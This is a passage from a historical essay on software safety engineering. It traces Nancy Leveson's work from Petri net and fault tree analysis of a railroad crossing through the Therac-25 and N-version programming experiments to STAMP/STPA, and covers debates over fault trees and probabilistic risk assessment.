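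They tried a recovery step for the mistaken raise command. If the computer's record of the gate's position is "down" but the gate is actually up, the system lowers the gate. The reachability graph for this version has 30 states, and in one of them the recovery starts although nothing has failed. This can happen just after the computer orders the gate down, when its record already reads "down" but the gate is still moving. They solved this by making the recovery step wait longer than the gate can take to close.

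Leveson and Stolzy did not discuss a drawback of this delay. With the illustrative numbers above, the system has to wait more than 9 seconds before it reacts, so if the gate goes up by mistake when a train is 5 seconds away, the train reaches the crossing first. One of the 30 states still has the train in the crossing with the gate up. The remedy shortens the hazard but does not prevent it, so by their definitions the crossing may be recoverable from this failure but is not fail-safe.

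### Trials and reception

The method became part of the Murphy project, the Irvine group's collection of safety techniques. In February 1986, Leveson wrote that nobody had yet tried it on a realistic system, so nobody knew how practical it was. Building the net was a substantial task, though she thought analysts might justify some of the effort by using the same net to study performance.

Students at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey studied Petri net safety analysis using military systems. In *A practical application of Petri nets in the software safety analysis*, Hayward (1987) modeled the safety arming device of a guided missile and proposed a systematic way to build the net from design information. In *Petri net modeling and software safety analysis*, Lewis (1988) investigated whether the analysis was feasible with P-NUT, a set of Petri net programs from Irvine. In *Petri Net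 and Fault Tree analysis*, McGraw (1989) combined Petri nets with fault trees, using the flight software of the A-6E, a Navy attack aircraft, as his example.

A year later, *Safety Analysis of Heterogeneous-Multiprocessor Control System Software* (Gill, 1990) turned the combination into a step-by-step procedure. Gill used both because a Petri net shows a system's structure and the order of events but represents the meaning of each event only abstractly, while a fault tree does the reverse. The analyst matches the hazard at the top of the tree to a transition in the net, then works down the tree and back through the net together, recording in a table which parts correspond. If this does not lead back to the starting state, the analyst extends the tree or makes an assumption and sees where it leads. A net built from the tree would be incomplete, because a fault tree omits all behavior unrelated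 to its hazard.

Gill continued with the A-6E, analyzing the hazard that a practice command launches a real missile. She concluded that the design of a planned software upgrade prevented it. Her net shows only a high-level outline of the control flow, so the result applies to the design at that level and not to the finished flight program. She also did not compare the combined method with either of its parts on effort or faults found. Shimeall, McGraw and Gill (1991), in *Software safety analysis in heterogeneous multiprocessor control systems*, conceded that Petri nets can do anything software fault trees can, but said the mechanics may be cumbersome.

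The best sign of industrial use comes from Hughes Aircraft, the company whose engineer had phoned Leveson in 1981. Goddard (1996), in *A combined analysis approach to assessing requirements for safety critical real-time control*, describes how Hughes paired Petri nets with failure modes and effects analysis to find incomplete, inconsistent and incorrect requirements early in a design. Leveson and Stolzy had hoped for this kind of early detection. Goddard reports positive results on several real systems, but this is a developer's account of its own method.

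Standards bodies knew of Petri nets but said little about how to use them. Ippolito and Wallace (1995) surveyed the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *A Study on Hazard Analysis in High Integrity Software Standards and Guidelines*. Petri nets appeared in the military standard MIL-STD-882B and in handbooks from the Air Force and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Early drafts of an IEEE standard on software safety plans listed them in an appendix, but later drafts dropped the appendix. Ippolito and Wallace found no document that defined Petri nets specifically for software hazard analysis, though they counted SFTA among three techniques that people had used for that purpose. This seems slightly unfair to Leveson and Stolzy, who had published procedures that cover software as part of a larger system, but it is probably a fair account of ordinary practice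 in 1995.

### The cost of searching every state

In 1985, Leveson and Stolzy warned that deciding whether a general Petri net can reach a given state takes at least exponential time and memory. Later work showed that the problem is far harder than that. Theorists study it in vector addition systems, which are equivalent to Petri nets. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019) set an upper limit on the difficulty using the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials. The function's value for the inputs 4 and 2 already has 19,729 digits. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021) proved a matching lower limit, so no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. The problem is easier if the dimension, roughly the number of places, is fixed, but how much easier is still an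 open question, according to *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (2026).

The Ackermann result concerns nets in which tokens can accumulate without limit, and most safety models don't need such nets. A net with n places, each holding at most k tokens, has at most (k + 1)ⁿ markings. The crossing model without failures has 12 places with at most one token each, so it has at most 2¹², or 4,096, markings, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. With 100 such places, the maximum is about 10³⁰. For bounded models, the obstacle is still the exponential growth that worried Leveson and Stolzy, so their reason for stopping at critical states still applies.

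The annual Model Checking Contest now compares programs that search Petri nets on a shared set of models. Its *Models for 2025* (2025) includes both bounded and unbounded nets. One model proposed for the contest, *Railroad crossing*, has a gate, a controller and an adjustable number of tracks, and each track adds another piece to the net.

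## From analyzing software to analyzing whole systems, 1986 to today

By 1986, Leveson's group had software fault trees and Petri nets, but its Murphy project had not yet combined them. Leveson admitted that the project was still a collection of isolated tools. One question she left open was how a Petri net analysis could guide a software fault tree. Students at the Naval Postgraduate School took up that question a few years later.

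Much of Murphy concerned design. Leveson did not think analysis alone could make a system safe, because the analyses are complex enough to contain errors and because removing every hazard may reduce performance too much. She therefore borrowed an order of preference from system safety, in which designers first try to make a hazard impossible, then try to prevent it with devices such as interlocks, then try to detect and contain it, and rely on warnings and training last. One software version of an interlock was the "baton", a variable that a program checks before running a dangerous function to confirm that the required earlier routines have run.

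She used a real turbine governor as an example of these ideas. Its less important functions ran on a separate processor, so losing them could not endanger the turbine. A small core could still close the steam valves within a few hundred milliseconds. The core used no interrupts except one that stopped the processor after a fatal memory fault. This let engineers predict what the core would do at any moment and test it more rigorously.

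The same 1986 report already contains much of the argument for which Leveson later became known. She blamed specification errors and the interfaces between subsystems, and wrote that the root causes of accidents often relate to poor management. But Murphy had no technique for analyzing management, and she still described many mishaps as sequences of related failures. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) presented this chain of failures as the traditional view that engineers need to extend.

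### The chemical reactor accident

An accident at a chemical plant in England shows why the difference matters. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz reported it in the early 1980s, and Leveson retold it in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water to the condenser that carried off the heat. The programmers were told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all its controls as they were and sound an alarm.

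One day the computer had just added catalyst to the reactor and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the cooling water stayed at a low flow. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

The program did what its specification required, but the instruction was ambiguous. It could mean holding the valves steady or holding the reactor steady. These usually have the same effect, but just after the catalyst is added, the temperature rises if the valves are held steady.

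Leveson's early methods could probably have found this. Suppose the program looked like this invented fragment:

```
add(catalyst)
while flow < full loop
    if alarm then hold
    else increase(flow)
    end if
end loop
```

For a software fault tree, the analyst assumes that the catalyst is in and the flow has stayed below full for longer than the reactor can withstand. This could happen if the alarm stayed on and the program kept taking the "hold" branch. The alarm is an input, and the code doesn't prevent it from being on at that moment, so the analyst traces this branch of the tree beyond the code to the gearbox.

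A Petri net could have exposed the problem before anyone wrote the code. The state with the catalyst in, the water low and the computer running normally is critical, because firing "increase water" leads to a safe state, while firing "alarm" removes the token that "increase water" needs. The obvious interlock keeps the catalyst out until the water is at full flow.

All this is easier to see in hindsight. Any analyst would list overheating as a hazard for such a reactor, but the analyst also has to see that doing nothing can cause it. Someone who believed that leaving everything alone was the safe response might draw a net in which the alarm only rings a bell. That net would contain the same mistake as the specification, so the accident would not appear in it.

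### Redundant programs

A popular proposal for making software reliable was to use several versions of a program, as hardware engineers did with unreliable parts. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from the same requirements, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The expected gain depends on the versions failing independently. If two versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, they fail together on only one in a million.

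In January 1986, Knight and Leveson published a test of this assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The experimenters then ran all 27 on a million more and checked the answers against another program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier study.

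Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, the expected number, given their individual failure rates, would have been fewer than 130. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one programmer forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the angle at the point chosen as the vertex can be either 0 or 180 degrees.

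Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities had also found that failures were not independent, and the evidence favors them on this point.

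They had never claimed that extra versions were useless, and their figures show a benefit. A single version failed on an average of about 700 inputs in a million, while a group of three, taking the majority's answer, failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the groups of three would have averaged about one failure in a million inputs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need.

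Knight and Leveson had checked their specification carefully, so the shared mistakes came from the programmers. A flawed specification is worse because every version written from it will have the same flaw. For example, three separately written programs at the English plant would all have kept the water low.

### Requirements, TCAS and the Therac-25

Around 1990 Leveson's group began studying requirements, and in 1991 she and her colleagues published criteria for checking whether a control system's requirements were complete. For example, a specification should define a response to every possible input in every state, and to the absence of an expected input. For the reactor, this would have meant deciding how the system should respond to an alarm in each phase of a batch, including the minutes after the catalyst goes in.

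The group's large test was TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Leveson and her colleagues wrote its requirements in a new language of state diagrams and tables, which they described in a 1994 paper. They designed the language so that aviation experts without training in mathematics or computer science could read and criticize the model. The specification also had to include the software's assumptions about the other aircraft, such as whether it is on the ground. Software acts on such assumptions whether or not they are true, an idea that became central to Leveson's later account of accidents.

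Her best-known investigation concerned the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Clark Turner published their findings in 1993. The manufacturer's fault tree for the machine left out programming errors and gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion, without justification. Much of the software came from an older model, the Therac-20. Leveson (2017) points out in *The Therac-25* that the same flaws had been harmless in that model because of its hardware design.

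In that article, Leveson writes that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors. The Therac-25 only partly fits this claim. One of its faults was a one-byte variable that the program increased by one on each pass instead of setting it to a fixed nonzero value. Every 256th pass, the variable rolled over to zero and the program skipped a safety check. This was a coding error, and working backward through the code from "beam on, check skipped" would have had a fair chance of finding it. But Leveson also blames the lack of self-checks in the software and of independent checks on the machine. This supports her larger point, because a safer design would not have let one such error injure anyone.

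In her textbook *Safeware* (1995), Leveson emphasized requirements and specifications and gave human abilities a key role. She still taught fault trees in it, for both hardware and software.

### STAMP and STPA

Leveson next questioned the idea of an accident behind these methods. While evaluating accident models at MIT, she studied five spacecraft losses and found that in most cases the components had worked as specified. *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes the most likely cause of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors in its legs gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software probably took the signal for a landing and shut down the engines 40 meters above the surface.

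STAMP, which Leveson published in 2004, treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, has a "process model" of the state of whatever it controls. It acts on this model and updates it from feedback. Accidents happen when the controls fail to keep the system within its safety constraints. This can happen because a part breaks, or because a controller has a wrong process model, follows a bad rule or receives feedback too late. Managers and regulators are controllers too, so STAMP can include the causes that Murphy could not analyze.

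STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, has four steps. In the English reactor, they might go like this. The analysts first name the losses, such as injury and the release of chemicals, and the hazard, an overheated reactor. Then they draw the control structure: the operators supervise the computer, the computer controls the catalyst and the water, and sensors report back. In the third step they look for unsafe control actions, which fall into four types:

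| How a control action can be unsafe | In the reactor |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it when it is needed | The computer does not increase the water after adding catalyst |
| The controller takes it when it is dangerous | The computer adds catalyst although no cooling is available |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The computer adds catalyst before the water reaches full flow |
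| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The computer stops increasing the water before it reaches full flow |

The fourth step is to find scenarios that explain each of these. The computer might stop increasing the water because a faulty sensor reports full flow, or because it is programmed to freeze on any alarm. The analysts can then write requirements that no catalyst may be added until the water is at full flow and that no alarm may interrupt the cooling.

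Someone still has to think of the alarm rule in the fourth step. But the last row of the table prompts the analysts to look for reasons the computer might stop early, even if they believe stopping is safe.

Much of Leveson's current approach comes from her work in the 1980s. She still starts from a list of hazards, uses a single model for people, machines and software, and aims to derive requirements before anyone writes code. She no longer assumes that an accident is a chain of failures, though STPA still covers failures as one kind of cause. She also now defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, instead of by the probability and severity of failures.

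Her 2026 paper applies STAMP to another chemical reactor, which exploded in 2014 at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. While workers were restarting it, a protection system closed the gas outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst.

Everyone had believed that the catalyst could not react with the liquid that warmed the reactor. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. People at Moerdijk still held the belief despite similar incidents at other Shell sites. An analyst could put "nobody repeated the tests" in a fault tree, but none of the templates for program statements would lead the analyst to it. In STAMP, the analyst asks from the start who was responsible for checking changes and what information they received.

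### The dispute over fault trees

In her 2026 paper, Leveson writes that attempts to extend the traditional methods to software have not worked in practice. Taken literally, this includes the software fault trees she and Harvey developed. She had argued in the spacecraft paper that fault trees were made for parts that wear out and are "not very effective against design errors", the only kind of error software has.

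This objection is strong against a tree that treats the computer as a box with a failure rate. It is weaker against software fault trees, which Leveson and Harvey developed to find design errors and used to find one in the FIREWHEEL program. On the Mars Polar Lander, an analyst working backward from "engines stop above the surface" would have reached the touchdown signal and had to find out what else could produce it, which the engineers who knew about the legs could have answered. In the 1980s and 1990s, Leveson and others recorded limits that are better reasons to look for another method, including the effort of analyzing large programs and the need for code or a detailed design.

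Leveson's 2020 *Communications of the ACM* column, *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?*, extends the argument. In passages quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent. She adds that no discrete mathematical model of a complex physical system is complete. This limit also applies to her own Petri nets, in which a crossing gate can only be up or down.

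The disagreement about requirements is smaller than the column suggests. The editors of a National Academies report that Leveson had criticized replied in Communications of the ACM that their report supported her arguments and identified the same misconceptions.

Leveson's objection to probabilities has changed least. In 1986 she warned of a "Titanic effect". The ship's designers had assumed that no more than four watertight compartments would flood, but the iceberg opened five, and people had neglected normal safety procedures because they trusted the ship. In 2017, after 30 years of investigating software-related accidents or reading reports of them, she wrote that in every case somebody had used a probabilistic risk assessment to argue that the accident could not happen. This is good evidence that such assessments can mislead, but it doesn't show how often they do, because a sample of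 accidents leaves out the systems that had an assessment and no accident.

She also points to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, which accepts only evidence that people can verify and therefore excludes predicted probabilities. Before the program began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine about every three years. In the next 54 years it lost none that SUBSAFE had certified. Engineers can therefore run an excellent safety program without predicted probabilities, though SUBSAFE did many other things that may explain its record.

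### Comparisons and combinations

Leveson considers a 2022 trial at a fertilizer plant the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP, the standard method in the process industry. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a design looking for the effects of deviations such as "no flow". Separate expert teams applied the two methods to the same system for removing carbon dioxide. Both teams used only the design information available before the plant opened, and neither team knew about a hydrogen fire that occurred there later.

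The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed the need to cut off the seal gas when the methanator, another part of the plant, shut down. The failure to cut off the gas had contributed to the fire. According to the abstract that MIT lists, the STPA team made recommendations that would have prevented the real events.

The blind design makes this better evidence than most. But the study covers only one plant, and John Thomas, who co-wrote it, also wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. It also provides little evidence about fault trees, since a HAZOP is a different method. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2024) claims that the systems approach is also "orders of magnitude less expensive". Supporting that claim would require a comparison of working hours.

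Nuclear engineers have a practical reason to keep fault trees, because they already use them to estimate the risk of a whole plant. In a 2021 project that Thomas helped lead, staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used STPA to find real control-system flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. The staff judged STPA a suitable complement to their existing work.

HAZCADS, a method from the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry research body, combines STPA with fault trees. Analysts use STPA to find unsafe control actions, then use the plant's fault trees to judge how much each one matters. They assume that the unsafe action happens and calculate how far the risk rises, so they don't have to invent a failure rate for the software. In Layton's motor circuit, with the same illustrative probabilities as before, assuming that the program keeps the relay coil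 energized raises the chance of an overheated wire from two in a billion to one in a million. The wire still overheats only if the motor shorts and the fuse fails, but overheating is 500 times more likely than in the original calculation.
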